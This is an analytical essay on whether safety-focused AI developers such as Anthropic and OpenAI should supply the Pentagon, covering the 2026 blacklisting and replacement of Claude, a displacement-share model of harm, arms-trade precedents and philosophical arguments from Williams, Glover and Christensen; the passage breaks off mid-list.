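# Should safety-focused AI labs supply military and intelligence customers?

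## The claim and the defence market it concerns

Military and intelligence agencies in the United States buy large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, from a few private developers. Two of those developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), present themselves as unusually careful about the dangers of the technology. Supporters of their defence sales often argue that the agencies will have AI whatever these companies do, so it is better for them to buy it from a careful developer.

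A "careful" supplier here is a developer that puts more effort into safety, or accepts tighter limits on use, than the rivals who would otherwise make the sale. The same company can be careful compared with one rival but not another, and its own publicity does not establish whether it qualifies.

### What the agencies buy and how it reaches them

Much of the work sounds like office work on classified documents. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) lists strategic planning, intelligence analysis and threat assessment among the uses, and promises a better understanding of languages important to such work. A later statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (Anthropic, 2026), added simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

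Some of this work is close to combat. Anthropic's usage policy, the written rules a customer accepts for using a model, was looser for the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) than for the public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon version allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those two barred uses are Anthropic's red lines, meaning the company says it will not permit them under any contract.

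The Pentagon runs commercial models on both unclassified and classified systems. Its GenAI.mil platform handles unclassified work. Classified networks, which only people with security clearances may use, are cut off from the public internet, so models there have to run on machines the government has approved for secrets. The Pentagon grades cloud hosting by "Impact Level". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified data, and level 6 covers data classified up to secret.

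Few companies hold level 6 approval, but a young AI developer can reach the network through one that does. TechPowerUp, drawing on the companies' press release, described how this worked for Claude in 2024. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, supplied the computing and a managed service for running models. Palantir, a contractor that sells data platforms to defence agencies, supplied the approved environment and the software analysts used, and Claude ran inside that software. Anthropic also needed its own clearance to support classified projects, and the court recorded that the vetting took 18 months. Under such an arrangement the developer may be two companies removed from the user, and Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model.

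OpenAI describes a shorter chain for its own classified work. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) summarises a contract under which the model stays in the cloud and OpenAI runs the safety stack, meaning the technical safeguards around a deployed model, such as trained refusals and programs that flag or block requests. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the model.

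The main steps up to the summer of 2025 were these:

- November 2024: Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announce that US defence and intelligence agencies can use Claude in Palantir's level 6 environment, as Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported.
- March 2025: the Pentagon begins using Claude Gov, a family of models for national security customers, through partners' platforms.
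- June 2025: OpenAI wins a Pentagon award of up to $200 million.
- July 2025: Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, win awards with the same ceiling, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

The four awards are better evidence of how the Pentagon chooses suppliers than of how much it has bought, because $200 million is only the most it can spend under each one. xAI got the same ceiling as Anthropic, even though, as Mathews (2025) noted, it had last been in the news because its chatbot praised Hitler. CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's digital and AI office, said in announcing the awards that it was also already giving staff access to models inside existing platforms, including Palantir's Maven Smart System.

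In February 2026 Anthropic refused an any-lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which bars its products from certain government systems on security grounds. The resulting litigation continues. The district court ruled for Anthropic in August, but in September an appeals court upheld a designation under a second law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic then sought a rehearing (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been moving its classified work to other vendors, and Emil Michael, an under secretary, said about 90% had already been moved (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

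### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the case for selling runs as follows.

1. Military and intelligence agencies will buy and use AI whether or not the careful supplier sells to them.
2. If the careful supplier stays out, a less careful rival will fill the gap.
3. The careful supplier's product, or the terms it attaches, leads to less harm than the rival's would.
4. Supplying gives the company influence over the rules and practice of military AI that it would not have from outside.
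5. The side effects of supplying, on the company's staff, on what people come to accept as normal and on competition between militaries, do not outweigh these gains.

Whether the first three premises favour a sale depends partly on displacement, the share of a supplier's sales that replaces sales a rival would otherwise have made. The rest is additional use, meaning military or intelligence use of AI that would not have happened without this supplier.

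A supplier can be safer than its rival on every task and still add to the total harm if the rival would have done fewer tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful supplier's model does 100 tasks for an agency and each causes one unit of harm, where a rival's model would have caused one and a half. If the rival would have done 80 of those tasks, staying out means 120 units of harm and selling means 100, so selling is better. If the rival would have done only 60, staying out means 90 units, so selling is worse. The two choices cause equal harm when the rival would have done two thirds of the tasks.

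This calculation does not include influence over the rules. A company whose model is no safer than its rivals' might still justify the sale if the sale led to a better rule being adopted, particularly one that also bound those rivals.

### Two arguments that often get mixed in

The sum above treats every military task as a harm, an assumption many supporters of defence sales would reject. They think democracies deserve the best tools available, because their armies and intelligence services protect people from worse governments. On this view additional use is a benefit, so the case for selling doesn't need the premise about rivals. It would even be stronger if there were no rival, since the agency would otherwise go without, whereas the careful-supplier argument would fail.

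Anyone who argues from democracy has to show that the models help the people who use them, and that the government in question will use them in the way that makes democracies worth defending. A supplier's carefulness may matter to both points, but the argument can begin without assuming it.

The other related argument is that companies have a duty to serve the country whose laws and institutions they operate under. That duty holds even if somebody else would do the job equally well, just as a citizen cannot refuse a jury summons because the next person on the list would make a good juror. This argument, too, does not depend on what a rival supplier would do, although it leaves largely open whether the company may attach conditions to its service.

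A person can hold all three views without contradiction. But if a defender of a sale is asked whether a rival would have made it instead, and answers that democracies need good tools, that answer may be true, but it replaces the claim being challenged with a different one.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have said

The plainest statement of the claim is in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave and why. It explains that Anthropic is building powerful AI despite fearing it because, if the technology is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground". This argument is about developing AI. A defence of military sales would have to add that safety-focused labs should not cede the Pentagon's business either, which the passage does not argue.

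When Anthropic writes about defence, it appeals mostly to democracy. Amodei's statement of February 2026 opens with the "existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". He does not warn in it that a less careful company would take Anthropic's place. He offers to help with a smooth move to another provider, which makes more sense if he wants the armed forces to have working tools than if he believes the replacement would do serious harm. He also appealed to duty in an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, saying the company was "willing to serve the national security of this country" within its red lines.

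Parts of the careful-supplier argument do appear in Anthropic's earlier announcements. When it won its award in July 2025, Anthropic used the premise about a better product as a sales pitch, writing that safety testing and strict usage policies made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national security work. The premise about influence appeared a month later, when Anthropic (2025) set up an advisory council of former officials and said that it would help develop standards for a "race to the top" in responsible national security uses.

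OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the fullest version of the claim when he spoke to staff on 3 March 2026, days after OpenAI signed its classified contract. Business Today (2026) reported that he predicted at least one other company, presumably xAI, would in effect tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". At the same meeting, according to CNN (2026), he said that governments should work with labs that enforce safety standards rather than with companies that have fewer protections. Altman thus described a careless rival and gave a reason to prefer OpenAI to it.

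OpenAI gives other reasons in its published account of the contract. It says that the US military needs strong models because potential adversaries are adopting them, that "we want the people defending the United States to have the best tools", and that it hoped to calm relations between the government and the AI labs. It does claim better safeguards than earlier contracts had, and it says it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, which was a bid for influence over the whole market.

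OpenAI had stated that ambition in October 2024, before it held any such contract, when it wrote that it wanted to help set norms for national security uses (OpenAI, 2024). In the principles it published in July 2026, OpenAI combines all these arguments: democracies should not lack tools that their adversaries have, the company has a "practical and civic reason" to work with American institutions, and working with agencies can help them spot risks and write better guidance. The principles present an authoritarian state as the rival and do not mention a competing vendor that would sell with fewer scruples.

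The two companies also disagree about which of them is more careful. OpenAI claims its deployment has more guardrails than any earlier classified deployment, "including Anthropic's". Amodei called OpenAI's approach to its deal "safety theater" in a leaked memo that Fortune (2026) described.

### Who objects

Some critics think the technology is unfit for military and intelligence use, whoever sells it. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once worked with OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers leading AI companies far too cavalier about deploying generative AI in high-risk settings. Pentagon officials object to the conditions suppliers attach, not to the sales. Fortune (2026) reported that their spokesman wrote "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions. Moral objectors hold that a wrong act is still wrong even if someone else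 is ready to do it. Others fear that respectable suppliers make military AI seem normal, or that each sale pushes rival armies to move faster. Some people in the AI safety movement doubt that Anthropic's record justifies calling it a careful supplier. Critics outside the United States point out that a ban on mass surveillance of Americans leaves everyone else unprotected.

### What would count as evidence

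The easiest premise to support in outline is that agencies will buy AI in any case. The evidence for it includes budgets, awards to several vendors at once and programmes that continue after a supplier leaves, though any project that an agency cancels or delays for lack of a supplier is evidence against it. How much AI agencies would use is harder to establish, because people use a good tool more than a poor one. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems, which lacked features such as the ability to build AI agents. If a better supplier closed that kind of gap, some of the resulting use would not have happened otherwise.

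A replacement contract alone does not establish the premise about rivals. It also matters how soon the new vendor took over, how many of the old tasks its model could do, and whether the vendor was less careful. If a vendor with equally strict terms takes over, refusal has done little harm, and the argument for selling loses its force.

Evidence that the careful supplier's product leads to less harm would have to come from use, such as errors that its safeguards caught, requests that it blocked, and independent tests of the military version against a rival's. The public version is a poor guide to the military one. Anthropic advertises that Claude Gov refuses less often when it handles classified material, which may be just what an analyst needs but means that results from ordinary Claude do not carry over. Contract language is even weaker evidence unless someone can check compliance. Secrecy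 makes all of this evidence hard to obtain, and it hides successes as well as failures.

Influence is easier to trace. A supplier could point to a rule or contract term that the agency first resisted and then accepted, ideally one that outlasted a change of officials. The supplier would also have to show that the gain came from supplying the agency. OpenAI says in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that it backs legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but a company with no defence contract can lobby for the same legislation.

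The side effects of selling are the hardest to measure. The evidence against selling would include resignations, staff who stop raising objections, policies that loosen after a lab wins a contract and foreign governments that cite American purchases to justify their own programmes. Each could have other causes, and some would take years to appear. Cryptography and weapons research offer older cases in which scientists and companies faced a similar choice, and the results can be studied over decades.

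## Whether another supplier would fill the gap

A rival might have made all of a careful supplier's sales, or only a few of them, and its product might have been slightly worse or far worse. One formula combines these two unknowns. The direct effect of supplying is

s × (v_c − d × v_r)

Here s is the amount of use the careful supplier provides, v_c is the value of one unit of that use, and v_r is the value of one unit of use from the rival. A value is negative if the use does harm. The displacement share, d, is the fraction of these sales that a rival would have made, from 0 for none to 1 for all. If the careful supplier sells, it provides s units worth v_c each. If it stays out, a rival provides d × s units worth v_r each. The formula is the difference between those two totals.

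This example uses s = 100, v_c = −1 and v_r = −3, so the rival's product does three times as much harm per use. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Displacement (d) | Total value if the careful supplier sells | Total value if it stays out | Effect of selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −300 | +200 |
| 0.5 | −100 | −150 | +50 |
| 1/3 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −100 | −60 | −40 |

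With full displacement, selling reduces total harm by 200 units. With d = 0.2, the rival would have supplied only 20 units of use and done 60 units of harm, so the sale increases total harm by 40 units, even though the rival is three times as harmful per unit of use. The break-even value of d is v_c divided by v_r, which is 1/3 here. It was two thirds in the earlier example, where the rival was one and a half times as harmful.

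A defender of a sale can argue either that displacement is high or that the rival is much more harmful. If the rival is ten times as harmful, the sale breaks even when displacement is only a tenth. If the rival is equally harmful, the sale breaks even only when displacement is complete, so at best it adds no harm. Companies therefore have a motive to exaggerate how reckless their competitors are, and such claims need as much checking as claims about displacement.

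For people who think military AI does good, a rival's willingness to supply it weakens the case for selling instead of strengthening it. If v_c and v_r are both +1, the effect of selling is 100 × (1 − d). When a rival would have made the sale anyway, d is 1 and the effect is zero.

A single figure for d can also mislead, because rivals can take over some tasks more easily than others. Many vendors, for example, can supply a model that summarises documents. Suppose 90 of an agency's 100 tasks are of that kind, cause no harm, and would go to a rival if this supplier declined. The other ten cause ten units of harm each, and only this supplier's model can do them. Average displacement is 0.9, but the sale causes 100 units of harm that would not otherwise have happened.

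Cyber operations may be a task where a supplier is hard to replace. The National Security Agency, the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, was reportedly using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model in spring 2026 despite the government's ban on the company (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). Mythos was said to have significant cyber warfare abilities. If the agency kept using a banned company's model, it probably had nothing as good to replace it with.

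### What makes a supplier easy to replace

One capable and willing rival is enough to bring d close to 1. By July 2025 the Pentagon had made awards to three AI developers besides Anthropic. Further rivals matter mostly if one of the others falls behind or rejects the government's terms.

A much weaker substitute cannot do some of the tasks at all, while a slightly weaker one can do them but people use it less often. In February 2026 a senior administration official conceded that competing models "are just behind" (Axios, *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). Such gaps may not last. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's move away from Claude, told Vincent that the industry's leader changes every month, maybe every week.

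Security clearance can delay a rival for longer. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months. If a rival began the process only after the careful supplier had declined, the agency would have to wait, but a rival that already had clearance could start almost immediately.

A claim that "someone else would have done it" needs to specify a period, because d depends on both the rival's delay and the length of time counted. Suppose a rival would have arrived 18 months after the careful supplier and then done all the same work at a steady rate. Over two years, the rival would have covered six months out of 24, so d is 0.25. Over five years, it would have covered 42 months out of 60, so d is 0.7. With the harm values in the table, selling does net harm over two years and net good over five.

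An agency that changes suppliers has to rebuild software, retrain staff and get new security approvals. This takes money and time, so a supplier is hard to remove once it is in place, but it doesn't stop an agency that has not yet chosen a supplier from picking a safety-focused lab's rival.

The value of d also depends on how an agency sets its AI budget. If the sum is fixed, money that doesn't go to one lab will probably go to another, so d is high. If officials raise the budget because staff like a product, some of the extra spending pays for additional use. Public figures help little in telling these cases apart, because the 2025 awards set only a ceiling on spending.

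The hardest question is whether the first supplier creates the demand that later suppliers meet. An IT contractor quoted by StratNews Global said the Pentagon's career IT people hated losing Claude because "they had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". If Claude did win those operators over, some of their later use of ChatGPT or xAI's Grok is also a consequence of Anthropic's entry. The formula would leave out that use because it includes only the careful supplier's own sales.

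That is one remark from one contractor, and there is evidence that managers also created demand. Another official told Vincent that staff had to run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office, a rule meant to force them to learn. This official was talking about GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform, which opened in December 2025. With managers pushing that hard, much of the demand would probably have appeared without Claude, though perhaps later.

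### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The premise that another supplier would fill the gap came closest to being tested after 27 February 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he would blacklist Anthropic over its red lines. President Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude. Earlier that month, an Anthropic spokesperson had told Axios that Claude was the first model of its kind on classified networks. For a time it was also the only one, and Michael later said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model".

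OpenAI took only hours to announce a deal to replace Claude, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Ten defence start-ups backed by a single investor were replacing Claude within days, McNamee reports in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

The Pentagon could not move so fast. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement, and the campaign relied on Maven, a targeting programme that had continued after Google withdrew in 2018. Claude ran inside Palantir's Maven software, which McNamee reported used classified data to identify targets and rank them in real time. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's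 *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models," but the magazine reported that reworking everything people had built around Claude was the hard part. A contractor told StratNews Global that recertifying those systems for military use could take months.

In the meantime, staff who had used Claude to query large datasets were in some cases doing the job by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel, an official said in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Software developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which several people described as widely used in the Pentagon. Another senior official replied that developers should not depend on one tool. Displacement on the tasks done by hand was below 1 for those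 weeks, because no rival model was doing them.

The pool of possible suppliers grew during the spring. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and combatant commanders were calling small AI start-ups. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its secret networks and its most highly classified ones, known semi-officially as Impact Level 7. They were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI) and Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia.

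Not all eight agreements gave the Pentagon a replacement for Claude. The signatories included cloud companies and a chip maker as well as model developers, and Michael described Microsoft and Amazon's cloud arm as infrastructure companies. Breaking Defense reported that some of the firms were still settling the details, and the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or how much it was paying. More than five weeks later, it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

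On 10 September, Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. On 5 October, an official told the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's Spanish-language article, published by Acento as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), also cited several people familiar with the matter who said the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before for research, analysis and intelligence gathering. Hegseth's deadline had been the end of August, and nobody explained the delay.

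Accounts conflict over how quickly Maven moved off Claude. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which retold the BBC's findings, reported that Claude was still in Maven more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. Michael had reason to make the move sound quick, because the government was defending the blacklisting in court. Most of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and some were contractors who may have had their own work to protect. Both sides agree that the move was nearly complete by the end of September, about seven months after it began.

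Michael's figure of 90% is also hard to interpret. He did not say whether he was counting programmes, users or requests, or whether a task that staff had given up would count as moved. The most useful figure for estimating d would be total AI use on classified networks before and after the change, because a programme can switch vendors completely while its staff use the new model half as much as the old one.

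Opinions of the replacements differ as well. The contractor who spoke to StratNews Global in the first weeks after the ban said that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Six months later, Michael said that people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Both may have been right when they spoke, because Michael was describing newer models. The official who told Vincent about working much faster with Claude at home was comparing it with GenAI.mil, so that complaint is weak evidence about the classified replacements.

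Besides d, the value of the sale depends on whether the replacements were less careful, and the record on that is mixed. Michael told CNBC that Anthropic had not wanted to work with the Pentagon in the way the Pentagon wanted, which suggests that the new suppliers were more accommodating. But Scientific American reported that OpenAI added limits on surveillance after signing its deal, which brought its terms closer to Anthropic's. If a replacement does only a fifth more harm per use than Claude did, the break-even displacement rises from one third to five sixths. The argument would then turn against selling if rivals took over less than five sixths of the work.

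### Leaving and never entering

Claude's removal is evidence about what happens when an established supplier leaves, but a lab deciding whether to make its first defence sale needs to know what would happen if it never entered, which could be quite different.

By February 2026 the Pentagon already knew what a language model could do on a classified network. Analysts relied on one routinely, Palantir had built software around one, and commanders were using the results in a war. Any replacement for Claude met demand that already existed. If Anthropic had stayed out in 2024, a rival would have had to create that demand or wait for the Pentagon's leaders to do so. The near-total replacement of Claude may therefore overstate how much of its earlier use a rival would have supplied.

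The slow pace of the replacement, by contrast, could lead readers to overestimate how hard it is for another supplier to fill the gap. Much of the delay came from removing Claude from systems built around it. A rival entering an empty market would still have needed clearance and an approved place to run its model, but it would have had no existing systems to rework.

The Pentagon also never had to do without a model. It kept using Claude on classified networks while it prepared alternatives, and Anthropic wanted it to have that access. Michigan Public reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said troops should not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". An abrupt withdrawal would have been a harsher test of whether the military could replace Claude. The military might have been unable to manage some tasks for months, or the emergency might have made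 officials approve a substitute much faster.

The political circumstances were unusual too. The president had ordered the change, the defence secretary had set a deadline, and the government was publicly committed to showing that it could cope without Anthropic. A lab that quietly declined to bid would not prompt an effort on that scale to replace it. Agencies might buy from another supplier, or a project might lapse because no senior official cared enough to save it.

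What would have happened without Anthropic depends mostly on when another lab would have reached the classified networks. OpenAI is the obvious candidate, since it had a Pentagon award by June 2025. If OpenAI would have reached those networks within about a year of Anthropic anyway, Anthropic mostly brought military use forward, and displacement would rise with every year the work continued. If OpenAI entered partly because Anthropic had gone first, displacement was lower than the speed of OpenAI's February deal suggests. We can't tell from the replacement of Claude which of these is closer to the truth.

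Still, the case rules out some extreme claims. Anthropic was replaceable for most classified work within about seven months, so a lab in its position in 2026 could not expect to stop the military from using AI by withdrawing. But the return to manual work and the months of reliance on a blacklisted product show that a substitute is not available as soon as a supplier refuses.

### The same argument in the arms trade

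Arms exporters have long had to consider what their customers would do without them, and the usual answer is that they would buy from someone else. In *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023), the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, examines whether governments that the United States cuts off do turn to its competitors. The paper leaves aside the ethics of arms sales.

The paper's general answer is that governments can replace a supplier, but the difficulty varies a great deal. Drawing on work by Christian Catrina, a scholar of arms dependence, it lists the factors that matter. A government that feels under serious threat has more to lose from a break in supply. It is less dependent if it can make its own weapons or already buys from several countries. Otherwise it needs an available alternative that it can afford and that is politically acceptable. It must also be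 able to maintain the new equipment, train people to use it and make it work with what it already has. Small arms are easier to replace than advanced fighter aircraft because many countries make comparable small arms.

Pakistan is the paper's example of partial replacement. When the United States suspended arms transfers, Pakistan bought more from China, but during the Cold War China supplied mostly small arms and other less advanced equipment. Pakistan still bought very little from the Soviet Union, the only exporter with technology comparable to America's, because changing sides in the Cold War was so difficult. China has since begun to offer more modern systems, including a jointly produced fighter, but Pakistan has kept making narrow concessions to keep its American F-16s flying.

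Turkey had built its forces around NATO equipment, which limited its choice of suppliers. When it could not buy from the United States, it bought overwhelmingly from other NATO members, and those countries often coordinated their restrictions. Turkey did buy a Russian air defence system, the S-400, and lost its place in the American-led F-35 fighter programme as a result. It then pressed Washington for more F-16s and refrained from activating the Russian system. Over the longer term, the American embargo of 1975 to 1978 encouraged Turkey to build up its own arms industry, and the imported share of its defence equipment later fell from 70% to 30%.

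Replacement in these cases was slow, incomplete or of lower quality, so d was often well below 1 for years. The Pentagon was in an easier position than Turkey or Pakistan because its alternative suppliers were American companies, it had plenty of money, and Claude's competitors were only slightly behind. Like them, it had trouble integrating replacements, which accounts for much of its delay. Even so, a rich government can probably replace one domestic AI supplier with another faster than the arms cases suggest.

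Displacement seems to depend partly on what the other suppliers decide. When NATO governments restricted sales to Turkey together, Turkey had fewer alternative suppliers. If every leading American lab refused the same use, the Pentagon would find it much harder to get a substitute, even if it could replace any one of the labs. In February 2026 the labs did not all refuse, and OpenAI signed the same day.

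The paper also says that a complete embargo may force a buyer to find another supplier, whereas a narrow condition is less likely to make switching worthwhile. Anthropic's case doesn't fit this pattern well. The company asked for only two exceptions, and the Pentagon still went through months of disruption to avoid them. The paper does allow that buyers may also leave over conditions that conflict with what they see as their core interests, and Pentagon officials described any company limit on lawful use in roughly those terms.

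The short study draws on desk research and a few interviews, and it calls for quantitative work on what buyers do after a cut-off. Its most useful contribution to the argument about AI labs is the logical point that a supplier gains influence only if the buyer depends on it to some degree. If the buyer can easily get the same thing elsewhere, the threat to withhold it carries little weight. This is a problem for anyone who defends a sale by arguing both that rivals would step in at once and that supplying brings influence. The two claims can both be true at different times. In March 2026 the Pentagon could not run its campaign in Iran without Claude, but by October it no longer needed Claude.

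## Whether "someone worse would do it" justifies doing it

If a rival would immediately take over all of a careful supplier's work and do more harm with it, the displacement formula favours selling. But the formula compares only totals, and many people think other things also affect what someone may do. Philosophers have argued about this for fifty years, often with weapons work as their example.

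### A chemist and his keener rival

The British philosopher Bernard Williams described the best-known case in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which puts a damaging strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The chemist replies that the research will continue anyway, and that the post would go to someone without scruples who would probably push it along faster. He wants George to have the job partly because this other candidate alarms him.

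Under utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, George should accept. If he refuses, the theory implies that he is as responsible for what the rival then does as if he had brought about the same result himself. Williams called this negative responsibility. He thought it left out the common idea that people are responsible for their own actions in a way that they are not for anyone else's.

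Williams used "integrity" to mean the connection between people's actions and the commitments they build their lives around, such as the abolition of chemical weapons, rather than honesty or clean hands. A utilitarian counts George's commitment as one satisfaction among everyone's, and tells him to drop it when doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. Since that total depends on what the rival wants, the rival's plans end up determining what George does with his life. Adding George's distress to the total would not solve the problem, because he would then be treating his objection as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other feelings, and no longer as a judgement that the work is wrong.

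Williams wrote that these considerations do not by themselves solve such dilemmas, but he did give a verdict on George: seen in this light, the utilitarian solution "would be wrong". In a companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots one himself. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, so he did not believe that people must never do something terrible to prevent worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) warns against reading the two stories as counterexamples, because he was mainly interested in what kinds of consideration should enter the decision. That seems right about his purpose, but the entry also says he denied that the utilitarian answers were wrong, which is plainly incorrect about George.

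George's case only partly fits the AI labs. He thinks the research should not happen at all, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI say they want democracies to have military AI. His case is closer to that of a lab deciding whether to keep a red line. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give up its two limits, and OpenAI signed a deal within hours. If "someone worse would do it" were a sufficient reason, Anthropic should have dropped both limits and stayed, as long as it would have been even slightly safer than its replacement. Anyone who approves of both the original sale and the later refusal therefore needs another reason. They might predict that refusing would do more good in the long run, or hold a view like Williams's, that there are some things we should not do ourselves, whatever a rival does.

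Jonathan Glover defended the other side in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), where he argued as a consequentialist, judging acts by their outcomes. He named the opposing view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. In Glover's view, someone who refuses to do wrong while others suffer for his refusal cares too much about his own character. He also thought that people can overrule a moral feeling without losing their sense of who they are. Someone revolted by animal experiments may consider the medical value of the research and decide that the first reaction was excessive. And we can admire a man who cannot bring himself to shoot a villager even if we believe he made the wrong decision.

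Glover's reply is most convincing in the case of Jim, who can save nineteen identifiable people and hears them begging him to accept. By taking the job, George would slow weapons research only somewhat, and he has just his colleague's word that he would. A lab that sells to the Pentagon is usually in a position more like George's than Jim's.

### Harms that a replacement does not cancel

Glover did not conclude that scientists should take weapons jobs, because refusing has other effects even if someone else would do the same work. A scientist who declines can look for more useful work that the other candidates might never have considered. Refusing on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such research without seeming hypocritical. Taking the job in order to work slowly requires constant deceit,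 which is hard to confine to one part of a life. Some effects, which Glover called spirals, also reinforce themselves, as when each person who sells a currency makes others more likely to sell.

Glover accepted that such effects will sometimes be too small to matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have no good consequentialist reason to refuse, and Glover thought we should accept the argument in that case. He added that it might sometimes be better not to publicise this.

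A leading AI lab is well known and has other customers. Williams set aside the effect of George's example on other people because George was not a public figure, but it would be unreasonable to set aside that effect for OpenAI or Anthropic. A lab therefore has more side effects to account for than George had. Its prominence may also increase the good it can do as a supplier, so prominence alone doesn't settle the matter against selling.

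James Christensen, a political theorist at the University of Essex, identified a further harm that remains even if another supplier would have made the sale. *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* examines what he calls the inconsequence argument, that a government may sell weapons to an oppressive regime if the regime's victims end up no worse off than they would have been without the sale. After Hong Kong police used British tear gas on protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, defended the sale by saying "They could buy CS gas from the US."

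Christensen first asks what the seller knew. A seller who never checked whether the sale would make a difference cannot take credit if it happens to make none. The seller needs to know not only that other suppliers exist, but also how much they would provide, when and at what price. Britain sometimes issues export licences with no limit on quantity, and a government that does not know how much it has allowed can't plausibly say that the sales changed nothing. An AI developer that cannot see how much an agency uses its model, or for what, has the same problem.

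His main reply applies even when the seller is right that someone else would supply the weapons. If a regime buys its tear gas from Britain, that sale replaces one from the United States. But both countries can offer the regime tear gas and invite it to arms fairs at the same time. Victims who learn of these offers can reasonably conclude that each seller cares little about what happens to them. Christensen calls the resulting injury an expressed harm. Because it occurs only if the victims experience the insult, a consequentialist can count it as a loss of welfare. Each seller's offer can therefore add to the harm, even if its sale would only replace another seller's.

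A seller who would withdraw if the sale made a difference can still cause the same harm, because victims cannot see that intention. Christensen suggests such a seller might prove its good faith by giving some of the profits to the victims' cause, though he doubts any government would do this. He does not think expressed harm alone settles the question, since a sale might also do good that outweighs it.

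His examples are oppressive regimes, and the Pentagon is a different kind of customer. The nearest equivalent may be the offence felt by people abroad who read that a lab forbids mass surveillance of Americans but says nothing about them. Every lab that adopts such terms can add to that offence. This harm is minor compared with choosing the wrong target, but it disproves the claim that a sale adds no harm if another supplier would have made it.

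### Selling to keep a worse supplier out

The careful supplier claims that its sale makes things better, not just that it changes nothing. Christensen tests a claim of this kind in *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*. British politicians defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen by saying that the sales gave Britain influence, which it used to press the Saudis to obey the laws of war. Christensen thinks that if Britain had stopped selling, a "Backup Supplier" would most likely have provided comparable weapons and gained the influence instead. In that case, the defence works only if the replacement would have restrained the Saudis less than Britain did. Christensen calls this kind of involvement substitution intervention.

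He accepts that it can be right, and imagines a case in which a terrorist is running towards a crowded market and only Chris is in a position to shoot him. Anne and Ben can each throw Chris a gun. Shooting with either gun would injure too many bystanders to be justified, but Anne's is more accurate, and if she throws hers, Ben will keep his. Anne seems to act permissibly if she throws her gun, because Chris would otherwise shoot with Ben's and put the bystanders in more danger.

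A real seller has more to prove, because arming a force that fights unjustly is presumably wrong. Christensen therefore puts the burden on Britain to show that it has not run an undue risk of making matters worse. This is harder to show when Britain doesn't know which country would replace it as the seller. If France would certainly step in and impose almost no limits, Britain need only be slightly stricter than France. But if Australia might step in with moderately strict limits, Britain's limits have to be stricter than Australia's.

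Britain must also make up for four costs of its own involvement:

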